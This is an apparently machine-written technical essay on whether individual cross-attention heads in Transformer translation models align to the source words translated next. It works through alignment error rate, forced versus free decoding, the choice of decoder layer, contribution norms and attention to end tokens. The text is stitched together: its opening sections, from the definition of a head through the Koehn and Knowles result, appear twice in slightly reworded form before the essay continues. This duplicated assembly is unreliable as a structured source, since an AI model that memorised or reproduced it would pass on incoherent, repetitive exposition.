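# Testing whether individual attention heads in translation models align to particular source words

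## What it means for an attention head to point at a source word

An attention head is one of several parallel units in a layer of a neural network, and it spreads weight over the positions of an input. In a machine translation system, some heads spread their weight over the words of the source sentence, computing new weights before the system writes each word of the translation. The weights of one head are positive and add up to one. When plotted on a grid of source words against translated words, they often look like a map of which word came from which, so people say that a head points at the source word with the largest weight. This phrase mixes the observation that a weight is the largest with a hypothesis about what that weight does inside the network.

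### Inside a Transformer translator

The attention heads discussed here are part of the Transformer, a network design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. A Transformer translator has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the source sentence and produces one vector for each position in it (512 numbers in the original base model). The decoder writes the translation from left to right. At each step, it uses the encoder's vectors and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. It then adds one entry to the translation and repeats the process until it produces the end-of-sentence symbol. The simplest method is to choose the most probable entry each time, while beam search keeps several partial translations and drops the lower-scoring ones as it goes.

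The entries are tokens, and many tokens are smaller than words. A common method for making them, from Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, starts with single characters and merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol, repeating this thousands of times. Frequent words end up whole. The surname Elabdellaoui, an example from Koehn and Knowles (2017), *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, stays in six pieces: E, lab, d, ell, a, oui. Getting a weight for each source word therefore requires combining the weights on its pieces, which Koehn and Knowles did by adding them. Punctuation marks and the end-of-sentence symbol are also tokens, so a head can put weight on them. The final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence symbol are the end tokens of the source sentence.

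Each half of the translator is a stack of layers, six in the original. A decoder layer works in three stages. Self-attention draws on the words already written, cross-attention (the stage that matters here) brings in the encoded source sentence, and a small feed-forward network processes the result.

In that stage, head i has three learned matrices. One turns the decoder's current vector into a query qᵢ. The other two turn the encoder's vector at each source position j into a key kᵢⱼ and a value vᵢⱼ. The weight on position j depends on how well the key there matches the query:

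aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kᵢⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kᵢₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query vector (64 in the original), and the sum runs over all source positions. This operation, which exponentiates a list of scores and divides each by the total, is the softmax. The output of the head is the average of the values under these weights:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ

The layer then lays the outputs of its heads end to end, eight of them in the original, and multiplies the long vector by one more learned matrix W:

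c = [o₁, o₂, …, o₈] W

Splitting W into eight blocks of rows lets us write c as a sum, c = o₁W₁ + o₂W₂ + … + o₈W₈, in which each head contributes one term. The layer adds c to the vector from the previous stage, normalises the total and passes it on. Information about the source sentence can therefore reach the output through other heads or lower layers, regardless of what any one head does.

For example, a decoder translating the German sentence "Er hat Hunger." (word for word, "he has hunger") might have written "He" so far. One head might have the weights 0.05 on "Er", 0.70 on "hat", 0.15 on "Hunger", 0.06 on the full stop and 0.04 on the end symbol. Its picked source word, the word with the largest weight, is "hat". A second head with the weights 0.21, 0.24, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.17 has the same picked source word, although its output is close to a plain average of the whole sentence.

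Even the 0.70 is, strictly, a weight on the encoder's final vector at the position of "hat". In each encoder layer, every position can draw on every other, so that vector may also carry a good deal of information about "Er" and "Hunger". "The head points at the word" is shorthand for "the head gives its largest weight to the word's position".

### Rank and negative log-likelihood

After the last decoder layer, a matrix turns the decoder's vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The original English–German Transformer had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, so it produced about 37,000 probabilities at every step.

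Two numbers describe where a given word stands in such a list. Its rank is its place when the vocabulary is in order of probability, with 1 for the most probable word. Its negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. For the step after "He", with invented figures:

| Next word | Probability | Rank | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.60 | 1 | 0.51 |
| has | 0.20 | 2 | 1.61 |
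| feels | 0.10 | 3 | 2.30 |
| was | 0.05 | 4 | 3.00 |
| hungers | 0.03 | 5 | 3.51 |

All other words share the remaining 0.02. A lower NLL means a more probable word, and each extra point divides the probability by about 2.7. If all 37,000 tokens were equally probable, each would have an NLL of 10.5.

A word can rank near the top and still have a high NLL. If the model had given "is" a probability of 0.99, the second-ranked word might have had a probability of 0.004, which is an NLL of 5.5.

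Scoring a head this way requires a target-language word to look up, which is the translation of the source word the head points at. For a head on "hat", that word is "has", with rank 2 and an NLL of 1.61. For a head on "Hunger", it is "hunger", which might have a probability of 0.0005 at this step and an NLL of 7.6. The noun "hunger" does not occur in the natural translation, so a head can point at a relevant word and still get a bad score.

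### Word alignment and its error rate

A much older way to check whether a translator has matched up the right words is to compare its links with links drawn by people. Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, define a word alignment as a set of pairs (j, i), each linking position j in the source sentence to position i in the target sentence. One word may have several links or none. People disagree about many of them, especially in idioms and free translations, so Och and Ney had their annotators mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. With S for the set of sure links, P for the set of possible links (which includes all the sure ones) and A for the alignment under test, the alignment error rate is

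AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the bars count the links in a set. Authors usually multiply it by 100, and lower is better.

When "Er hat Hunger" is aligned with "He is hungry", the sure links are Er–He and Hunger–hungry. The link hat–is is only possible, since "hat" means "has". Suppose the largest attention weights give the links Er–He, Hunger–is and Hunger–hungry. Two of these three are in S, and the same two are in P, so AER = 1 − (2 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.20, or 20%. If hat–is replaces Hunger–is, the AER falls to 0. It is also 0 if "is" has no link, because AER does not penalize including or omitting a possible link.

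For scale, *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) lists an AER of 18.7 on a standard German–English test set for GIZA++, a statistical alignment program that predates neural translation.

### Attention as a soft alignment

The idea that attention weights show which word the system is translating is as old as attention in translation. Early recurrent translators, which processed a sentence one word at a time, encoded the whole source sentence in a single vector, and their output got much worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) also used recurrent networks in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, but kept one vector per source word and had the decoder take a weighted average of them at each step. They called the small network that computes the weights an alignment model, and treated each weight as the probability that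 a target word "is aligned to, or translated from" a source word.

The plots from Bahdanau and colleagues supported reading the weights as a word alignment. For "European Economic Area" and the French "zone économique européenne", the large weights ran backwards through the English phrase, matching the reversed French word order. Another of their examples was less clear. The English "the man" became "l'homme", and a translator has to know which noun follows to choose "l'" over "le" or "la". The model had weight on both "the" and "man" when it wrote "l'". Bahdanau and colleagues counted this as an advantage of soft weights over hard links, and it is one for translation. But it makes a word alignment harder to read from the weights, because useful weight can fall on a word other than the aligned one.

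Koehn and Knowles measured the agreement in recurrent translators for six language directions. They aligned each system's output to its input with a statistical tool and counted how often the source word with the most attention was the one the tool had linked. The match was between 72.5% and 78.0% in five directions, but only 14.9% in German to English, where the weights appeared to be off by one position. (Shifting every link in "Er hat Hunger" by one word gives an AER of 100.) The German–English system still translated well, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation. I think this is the most instructive of the early results because it shows that good translations don't imply well-placed weights.

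## What it means for an attention head to point at a source word

An attention head is one of several parallel units in a layer of a neural network, and it distributes weight over the positions of an input. In a machine translation system, some heads do this over the words of the source sentence, computing new weights before the system writes each word of the translation. Each time, a head's weights are positive and add up to one. On a grid with source words along one side and translated words along the other, the weights often look like a map of which word came from which, so people say that a head points at the source word with the largest weight. This phrase mixes the observation that one weight is the largest with a hypothesis about what that weight does inside the network.

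### Inside a Transformer translator

The attention heads discussed here are part of the Transformer, a network design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. In a Transformer translation model, an encoder reads the source sentence and produces one vector (512 numbers, in the original base model) for each position in it. A decoder then writes the translation from left to right. At each step, it uses the encoder's vectors and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. It adds one entry to the translation and repeats the process until it produces the end-of-sentence symbol. The simplest way to choose an entry is to take the most probable one every time. Beam search instead keeps several partial translations and drops the lower-scoring ones as it goes.

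The entries are tokens, and many tokens are smaller than words. A common way to make them comes from Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol. Frequent words end up whole, while the surname Elabdellaoui, an example from Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, stays in six pieces: E, lab, d, ell, a, oui. Getting weights over words therefore requires combining the pieces, which Koehn and Knowles did by adding up the weights on the pieces of each source word. Punctuation marks and the end-of-sentence symbol are tokens too, so a head can also put weight on them. The final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence symbol are the end tokens of the source sentence.

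The encoder and decoder are each a stack of layers, six in the original Transformer. In each decoder layer, self-attention draws on the words already written, then cross-attention brings in the encoded source sentence, and finally a small feed-forward network processes the result.

In the cross-attention stage, head i has three learned matrices. One turns the decoder's current vector into a query qᵢ. The other two turn the encoder's vector at each source position j into a key kᵢⱼ and a value vᵢⱼ. The weight on position j depends on how well the key there matches the query:

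aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kᵢⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kᵢₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query vector (64 in the original), and the sum runs over all source positions. This operation, which exponentiates a list of scores and divides each by the total, is the softmax. The output of the head is the average of the values under these weights:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ

The layer then lays the outputs of its heads end to end, eight of them in the original, and multiplies the long vector by one more learned matrix W:

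c = [o₁, o₂, …, o₈] W

If W is split into eight blocks of rows, W₁ to W₈, then c = o₁W₁ + o₂W₂ + … + o₈W₈, so each head adds its own term to c. The layer adds c to the vector from the previous stage, normalises the total and passes it on. Information about the source sentence can therefore reach the output through other heads or lower layers, whatever any one head does.

When a decoder is translating the German sentence "Er hat Hunger." (literally "he has hunger") and has so far written "He", one head might have weights of 0.05 on "Er", 0.70 on "hat", 0.15 on "Hunger", 0.06 on the full stop and 0.04 on the end symbol. The head's picked source word, the one with the largest weight, is "hat". A second head with weights of 0.21, 0.24, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.17 has the same picked source word, although its output is close to a plain average of the whole sentence.

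Strictly, even the 0.70 is a weight on the encoder's final vector at the position of "hat", not on the word itself. Each encoder layer can mix in information from every other position, so that vector may also carry much information about "Er" and "Hunger". "The head points at the word" is shorthand for "the head gives its largest weight to the position where the word stood".

### Rank and negative log-likelihood

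After the last decoder layer, a matrix turns the decoder's vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The original English–German Transformer had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, so it produced that many probabilities at every step.

Two numbers describe where a given word stands in such a list. Its rank is its place when the vocabulary is in order of probability, with 1 for the most probable word. Its negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. For the step after "He", with invented figures:

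| Next word | Probability | Rank | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.60 | 1 | 0.51 |
| has | 0.20 | 2 | 1.61 |
| feels | 0.10 | 3 | 2.30 |
| was | 0.05 | 4 | 3.00 |
| hungers | 0.03 | 5 | 3.51 |

All other words share the remaining 0.02. A lower NLL means a more probable word, and each extra point divides the probability by about 2.7. If all 37,000 tokens were equally probable, each would have an NLL of 10.5.

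A word can rank near the top and still have a high NLL. If the model had given "is" a probability of 0.99, the second-ranked word might have had a probability of 0.004, which is an NLL of 5.5.

To score a head this way, we look up the translation of the source word it picked. For a head on "hat", this is "has", with rank 2 and an NLL of 1.61. For a head on "Hunger", it is "hunger", which might have a probability of 0.0005 at this step and an NLL of 7.6. The natural translation does not contain the noun "hunger", so a head can be on a relevant word and still get a bad score.

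### Word alignment and its error rate

A much older way to check whether a system has matched up the right words is to compare its links with links that people have drawn. Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, define a word alignment as a set of pairs (j, i), each linking position j in the source sentence to position i in the target sentence. One word may have several links or none. People disagree about many of them, especially in idioms and free translations, so Och and Ney had their annotators mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. With S for the set of sure links, P for the set of possible links (which includes all the sure ones) and A for the alignment under test, the alignment error rate is

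AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the bars count the links in a set. Authors usually multiply it by 100, and lower is better.

In the sentence pair "Er hat Hunger" and "He is hungry", the sure links are Er–He and Hunger–hungry. The link hat–is is only possible, since "hat" means "has". If the largest attention weights give the links Er–He, Hunger–is and Hunger–hungry, two of these three are in S and the same two are in P, so AER = 1 − (2 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.20, or 20%. The AER would be 0 if hat–is replaced Hunger–is, or if "is" had no link at all, because AER does not penalize including or omitting a link that is only possible.

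For scale, *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) lists an alignment error rate (AER) of 18.7 on a standard German–English test set for GIZA++, a statistical alignment program that predates neural translation.

### Attention as a soft alignment

The idea that attention weights show which source word the system is translating is as old as attention in translation. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word after another. Earlier recurrent translators encoded the whole source sentence as a single vector, and their output got much worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau and colleagues kept one vector per source word, and the decoder took a weighted average of them at each step. They called the small network that computes the weights an alignment model, and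 treated each weight as the probability that a target word "is aligned to, or translated from" a source word.

The plots from Bahdanau and colleagues supported reading attention weights as word alignments. For "European Economic Area" and its French translation, which begins with "zone", the large weights jumped to "Area" and then moved backwards through the English phrase, matching the French word order. But another of their examples counts against this reading. The English "the man" became "l'homme", and choosing "l'" over "le" or "la" requires knowing which noun follows. The model had weight on both "the" and "man" when it wrote "l'". Bahdanau and colleagues counted this as an advantage of soft weights over hard links. It is an advantage for translation, but it also means that useful weight can fall on a word other than the aligned one.

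Koehn and Knowles compared attention with word alignments in recurrent translation models for six language directions. They aligned each model's output to its input with a statistical tool, then counted how often the source word with the most attention was the one the tool had linked to the output word. The match was between 72.5% and 78.0% in five directions, but 14.9% from German to English. In the German–English sentence they plotted, the weights were off by one position. Shifting every link in "Er hat Hunger" by one word would give an AER of 100. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the German–English result. That model still translated well, so good translations are not evidence that the attention weights are on the right words.

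Li reports that the largest attention weights of one recurrent translator gave an AER of 34 at best, compared with 18.7 for GIZA++. In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) asked whether closer agreement with human alignments goes with better word predictions. According to Li, the two were closely related for nouns and less so for verbs, yet the model translated verbs more accurately on average. For verbs, attention to words other than the aligned one was apparently useful. It may have gone to the verb's subject and object, which can settle what an ambiguous verb means.

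The systems discussed so far had a single set of weights per step. The original Transformer has 48 sets, from eight heads in each of six decoder layers, and its design doesn't specify which of them, if any, should be read as the alignment. Alkhouli, Bretschner and Ney (2018), in *On The Alignment Problem In Multi-Head Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation*, called alignment extraction "even less clear" for such models. They added up the weights over all heads and layers and took the source word with the largest total. When the model translated an adjective in one Chinese sentence as "strong", the largest total fell on the end of the sentence. Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, also found that having many layers and heads makes the weights harder to interpret. Adding up the weights also loses information, because four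 heads focused on one word and four on another give the same totals as eight heads that each split their weight evenly between the two.

### The claim and its four parts

In *Generating Diverse Translation by Manipulating Multi-Head Attention*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2020) claim that each cross-attention head in the last decoder layer aligns to a particular source word whose translation is highly likely to come next, and that the heads are spread over several such words. They also claim that selecting one head and copying its weights to the others controls which word the model writes next.

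In Sun and colleagues' illustration, the model has written "he said:", and three heads point at the Chinese words for "since", "decline" and "exports", any of which could be translated next. They call the source word a head picks the "referred source word" and the candidate word the "referred target word". Word alignment in the older sense links two finished sentences, whereas these heads compute their weights before the next word exists. If the claim is right, a head that points at "exports" when the model goes on to write "since" is doing what Sun and colleagues describe, but the AER would count it as an error. A poor AER for a single head therefore does not refute the claim, and a good one would not establish that the heads represent alternative next words.

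The claim contains four statements, and they need separate tests:

1. Concentration: a head puts most of its weight on one source word.
2. Dispersion: at the same step, different heads have different picked source words.
3. Likelihood: the model gives the candidate words a high probability of coming next.
4. Effect: where a head puts its weight makes a difference to what the model writes.

It is easy to assume by accident that a head concentrates its attention on one source word. Every head has a picked source word because one of its unequal weights must be the largest. This includes the head above, which puts 0.24 on "hat" and nearly as much on each of the other words. A test that starts from the picked words and goes on to ranks and NLLs does not measure how large the largest weight was.

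Dispersion can fail even when the other conditions hold, since all eight heads may point at the same source word, and that word may well be the one translated next. Sun and colleagues expect this at some steps. Their method for producing varied translations counts how many heads pick each source word and intervenes only if no word is picked by more than a set number of heads.

A head that still attends to "Er" after the decoder has written "He" is concentrated, and it may differ from all the other heads. But it fails the likelihood criterion, because "Er" has already been translated.

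Attention weights alone cannot establish whether a head affects the output. The lower layers may already have determined the next word by the time the last layer computes its weights, in which case a head could point at the right word at every step and contribute almost nothing. Testing for an effect requires changing or removing the head's activity while the model runs and seeing whether the output changes. Researchers call an explanation of a prediction faithful if it names what the model relied on, as opposed to what looks sensible to a person. The first three statements could all be true of a head that a faithful explanation would leave out.

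### Which translators still have cross-attention

The claim is about cross-attention, which some current translation models lack. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes the encoder–decoder design as still standard in machine translation, though decoder-only models are increasingly replacing it. Among the models with cross-attention, *Transformer-Based Low-Resource Language Translation* (2025) lists MarianMT (typically six decoder layers with eight heads each), mBART-50 (twelve decoder layers with sixteen heads each), and NLLB-200, which covers more than 200 languages.

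Large language models such as GPT, Llama and Qwen drop both the encoder and the cross-attention layers, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Such a model predicts each token from the tokens before it in one sequence, so the source sentence is the earlier part of the text, and self-attention has to relate the translation to it. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built two translators at Meta from the language model Llama 3, a decoder-only model that covers 1,600 languages and an encoder–decoder with cross-attention over individual tokens. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used large language models for all 23 translation directions of that year's competition, to draft a pool of translations and to choose among them by pairwise votes.

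## Choosing the layer, the decoding step and the quantity to read

For each head, Sun and colleagues picked the source word with the largest attention weight in the last decoder layer, just before the model writes the next word. Other researchers have read the same kind of translator at a different layer, one step later or by another quantity, and have reached very different answers about whether the heads align to source words. These choices come before any scoring, because a rank or an NLL describes whichever source word the researcher has picked.

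### Forced and free decoding

The attention weights at a given step depend on the source sentence and the translation so far, so the researcher has to choose which translation to feed the decoder. In free decoding, the decoder gets the model's own words, while in forced decoding it gets a fixed translation, usually a human one. Measuring alignment error rate normally requires forced decoding because, as Li explains, human annotators drew their links for a particular sentence pair, and the model's own translation will most likely differ from the one in that pair.

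Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, warn that forced decoding can make the model produce words to which it assigns low probability, which makes the attention weights noisy. They add that the network computes these weights before the next word is chosen, so a head can align correctly for the word the model would have chosen and still be counted as wrong when the human translation has a different word. *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (2020) likewise states that attention works well for alignment when the model translates greedily but is unreliable when a forced word is unexpected.

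The measured difference in alignment error rate (AER) between forced and free decoding is modest. Ding and colleagues averaged the weights of all heads in the last layer and got a German–English AER of 53.4 with forced decoding and 50.2 with free decoding. Free decoding had the lower AER in five of the six translation directions they tested. They had no human alignments for the model's own translations, so they built a reference with an automatic aligner, and part of the gap may come from that change. The model's translations were also more literal than the human ones, which makes them easier to align.

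Free decoding is the better default for a test based on ranks and NLLs. The claim is about which words are likely to come next when the model translates, and forced decoding gives probabilities that follow a beginning the model might never have produced. The test doesn't need human alignment links, since both scores come from the model. If a researcher also wants word alignments for the model's output, an aligner that ignores attention weights can supply them. *TransAlign* (2025) does this by comparing the vectors that a translation model's encoder produces for the two sentences.

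### The word going in and the word coming out

At each decoding step, the decoder takes in the target word it has just produced and outputs the next one, so an attention weight computed at that step could reflect the source word for either.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) gives a German–English example where the decoder has just received "a" and is about to output "student". Heads in the earlier layers give large weights to "ein", the source of "a", while heads in the later layers give large weights to "Schüler", the source of "student".

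Kobayashi and colleagues trained a translator with six decoder layers of four heads on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, using five different random seeds. With forced decoding, they added up the weights of the heads in each layer and took the source word with the largest total. They scored this word once as the alignment of the output word and once as the alignment of the input word. For output words, the best layer was the fourth or fifth, with an average AER of 47.7. For input words, it was the second, with 29.8. Averaged over all six layers, the two AERs were almost the same, 68.4 and 68.5, so the advantage of input words appears only in the right layer. A version with eight heads per layer gave 49.3 for output words and 38.7 for input words.

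Input words have an unfair advantage here because the decoder has already received the input word, which is always correct under forced decoding, but still has to predict the output word.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, turned this into an alignment method. To align a target word, they read the weights one step later than usual, when that word is the input. This cut the AER by 7.0 points for Romanian–English, 9.4 for French–English and 10.2 for German–English. These figures are for alignments that combine two models, one for each translation direction. They also reflect a change of layer, since the comparison method reads the second-to-last layer and the shifted one reads the third. The layer and the step have to be chosen together, because when Chen and colleagues averaged the weights over all layers instead, shifting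 by one step worsened the combined German–English AER from 39.8 to 45.5.

The pattern is clearest layer by layer. The German–English AERs below come from Garg and colleagues for output words and from Chen and colleagues for input words. The two groups trained different models, each with six decoder layers, but both tested on the same 508 sentence pairs and averaged over the heads in each layer.

| Decoder layer | AER for the output word (Garg and colleagues) | AER for the input word (Chen and colleagues) |
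|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 91.0 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 94.5 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 41.2 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 32.6 | 80.5 |
| 6 | 56.3 | 81.5 |

Layer 3 gives the best result in the table when the researcher assigns its attention weights to the input word. A researcher who assigned the same weights to the output word would conclude that the translation model has learned almost nothing about alignment.

Chen and colleagues also trained a small network to map the decoder's vector at each layer back to a word in the sentence. It identified the input word more than 98% of the time from any layer, and the output word 83.5% of the time from the best layer. So even near the top of the decoder, where the attention weights align to the next word, the vectors still contain information about the previous one.

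### What a test of the last layer can miss

For a claim about the next word, these results favour late layers over early ones, but not the very last layer. Garg and colleagues found that the fifth layer beat the sixth in all three of their language pairs. The scores, where lower is better, were 32.6 against 56.3 for German–English, 33.4 against 48.4 for Romanian–English, and 17.0 against 37.9 for English–French. They suggest that the last layer uses the alignment information from the layer below to compute something else. Chen and colleagues saw the last layer get worse at aligning output words towards the end of training, and similarly guess that its weights come to capture other information the translation needs.

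*Aligner-Encoders* (2025) describes a related pattern in speech recognition. In its 17-layer network, self-attention matches audio to text in layers 14 and 15, in every head and every example the researchers examined. By the final layer, the weights show an unrelated distribution, so someone who looked only at that layer would miss the alignment. This is only weak support because it involves a different kind of attention and a different task.

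A test in the last layer therefore applies only to that layer, and a failure there doesn't rule out heads in other layers that behave as claimed. The last layer also differs between models. Sun and colleagues used a two-layer decoder in most of their experiments, so their last layer comes directly after the first. The closest match among the alignment studies is a two-layer Chinese–English model in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019), which had an AER of 47.80 in the first layer and 77.38 in the last. In the paper's formulas, each decoder state starts from the word being aligned, which suggests that these scores are for the input word. If so, attention in the last layer mostly no longer matched the input word, as the claim requires. But the weights could have moved to the next word, the end of the sentence or anywhere else, and this AER doesn't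 show which.

The best layer also changes with the model. When Garg and colleagues trained a larger German–English translator with 16 heads per layer on more data, the AER of its second-to-last layer was 66.8, about twice that of the smaller model. In the English–German version, the AER was lowest in the fifth pass through the training data, at 42.7, and had risen to 66.5 by the end of training. It seems safest to measure every layer and report all the results.

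If a single layer is necessary, Chen and colleagues offer a way to choose it without human links. They train one model for each translation direction and extract an alignment from every layer of both. Six-layer models give 36 pairs of layers, and they keep the pair with the lowest AER when one direction's alignment is used as the reference. On German–English, this method selected layer 3 in both models, which was also the best layer when measured against the human links. However, they tested it on input words, and two models can also agree because they make the same errors.

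### Weight and contribution

The weights are only half of what a head computes. Each head adds a term oW to its layer's output, where o = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ and W is the head's own block of the output matrix. Because a matrix product distributes over a sum,

oW = (Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ) W = Σⱼ aⱼ (vⱼ W) = Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ

with fⱼ = vⱼW. Each source position contributes one vector, aⱼfⱼ, whose length is aⱼ‖fⱼ‖. A large weight on a short fⱼ adds very little. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed reading this length, which they call the norm of the weighted vector, in place of the weight.

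Suppose that a third head in the "Er hat Hunger." example has these values after the decoder has written "He":

| Source token | Weight aⱼ | Length of fⱼ | Length of aⱼfⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Er | 0.03 | 3.0 | 0.09 |
| hat | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Hunger | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| . | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| end symbol | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The end symbol receives 70% of the head's total weight but accounts for only about 6% of the contributions, measured by length. "Hunger" contributes the most, with 0.80 of a combined length of 1.12. A plot of the weights would make the head look as if it ignored the sentence.

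Kobayashi and colleagues observed this in trained networks. In BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, the weight on the separator token and the length of its transformed vector tended to cancel out, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. In their translation model, the end-of-sentence symbol often had large weights and short vectors.

Picking source words by contribution improved the alignments. The best layer's AER fell from 47.7 to 41.4 for output words and from 29.8 to 25.0 for input words. In the same comparison, GIZA++ scored 21.0 and fast_align, a faster statistical aligner, scored 28.4. Kobayashi and colleagues combined a layer's heads by adding their vectors for each source word and then measuring the length of the sum, because vectors from different heads can partly cancel.

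They found that the most active head aligned poorly with the next output word. When they scored only the head with the largest average contribution, its AER for output words was 87.1, which is close to no alignment at all. For input words its AER averaged 35.5, but four of the five trained models scored between 23.6 and 25.7, and the fifth scored 77.5. In the one trained model they examined head by head, heads with larger contributions had better alignments for input words and worse ones for output words.

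Kobayashi and colleagues did not establish why this happens. Part of the reason may be that they compared heads from all six layers, so a difference between early and late layers would show up as a difference between strong and weak heads. The result means that selecting heads by the size of their contribution is likely to select heads that align to the word just written, but it doesn't refute a claim about the last layer.

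Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a vector's length doesn't show whether it makes a particular word more or less probable. Gradient-based measures and interventions test that effect more directly. Measuring contribution by length is still a useful check on the largest attention weight, and it requires no extra run of the model.

### Attention to end tokens

Large weights on end tokens are common enough to decide the outcome of a test. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, studied them in the same kind of German–English translator that Kobayashi and colleagues used, with six layers of four heads. The end-of-sentence symbol's value vector had a length near zero in every head they plotted. Across five random seeds, they again found an end token with a near-zero value vector, though not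 always the same token. In the fifth model, it was the final punctuation mark.

A head can therefore add almost nothing by putting nearly all its weight on a token with an empty value vector. The layer adds the output of cross-attention to a vector that already summarises the translation so far, so the head leaves that summary almost unchanged. Researchers had earlier suggested that BERT uses its separator token for the same purpose, and called this a no-op. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also compared the encoder's final vectors and found that those of the end tokens pointed consistently away from those of all other tokens. They conjecture that the end tokens hold very little information about the sentence.

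They sorted the alignment errors into five kinds:

1. function or content words aligned to an end token;
2. words with no direct translation aligned to an end token;
3. the last pieces of a split word aligned to an end token;
4. function words aligned to the next content word;
5. words aligned to some other ordinary token.

The three kinds of error that involve end tokens made up 60.6% of all errors in the best layer for output words and 38.7% in the best layer for input words. So in more than half of the apparent failures to align output words, the attention had gone to a token that contributed little or nothing.

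Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that a model stops using the source sentence partway through a translation when the words already written are enough to predict the next one. They added random noise to the vectors of the source words, with a standard deviation of 1% of each vector's length, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. Then they did the same with the words already written. In their example sentence, "gentlemen" depended heavily on the words before it, as expected after "ladies and". The word "by" depended mostly on "begin", and "for" on "thanking". At all of these steps, the attention was largely on end tokens. The model writes the surname Burtone in three pieces. The first piece relied almost entirely on the source, and the later pieces also drew on the ones before them.

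The noise measurements that Ferrando and Costa-jussà describe come from that one sentence. For the whole test set, they counted how often words of each type had more than half of their attention on end tokens. This happened for 49.1% of adpositions such as "for" and "by", 33.9% of particles and 30.7% of subordinating conjunctions, compared with 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numbers. They conclude that function words are more prone to this. Their figures only partly support this conclusion, because determiners and auxiliary verbs are also function words but have rates of only 9.4% and 4.5%, while the rate for nouns is 24%. Reliance on earlier words fits the figures better, since the verb before an English preposition often determines which preposition is used.

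Li and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. They disabled one word at a time and checked whether the next word depended more on a source word or on an earlier word of the translation. About 30% of words depended more on the translation. For Chinese–English, the alignments extracted this way had an AER of 63.28 for those words and 32.97 for the rest. But fast_align, which has no decoder or attention, also did worse on those words (50.80 against 31.02), so some of them are hard to align for reasons unrelated to the attention heads.

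If end tokens are an off switch, one fix is to ignore them. Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on end tokens to zero after the model had computed them, then took the largest remaining weight. The AER fell from 47.7 to 39.3 for output words and from 29.8 to 23.5 for input words. Both are slightly better than the results Kobayashi and colleagues got from contributions. Ferrando and Costa-jussà take this as a sign that the remaining weights still favour relevant source words, even when the translation so far contributes most to the prediction.

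Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, went further and blocked attention to the end-of-sentence symbol inside the model. Averaging all the weights in their three-layer decoder still gave a German–English AER of 66.5. Averaging over layers probably explains much of that, but the heads may also have attended to another token to reduce the source's contribution. The fifth model of Ferrando and Costa-jussà shows that a full stop can serve this purpose.

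Masking needs more care in a test of individual heads than in a test of their average. When a head has 0.95 of its weight on the end symbol, masking that symbol always selects a source word from the remaining 0.05. Scoring that word as the head's alignment would be misleading, because the head is contributing almost nothing and the word hardly affects its output. Leaving the end symbol in is no better, because its translation is the end of the sentence, which is very improbable mid-sentence. The fairest treatment is to record that the head aligned to no source word and to report the masked result separately. Kobayashi and colleagues likewise counted an alignment to the end symbol as no alignment.

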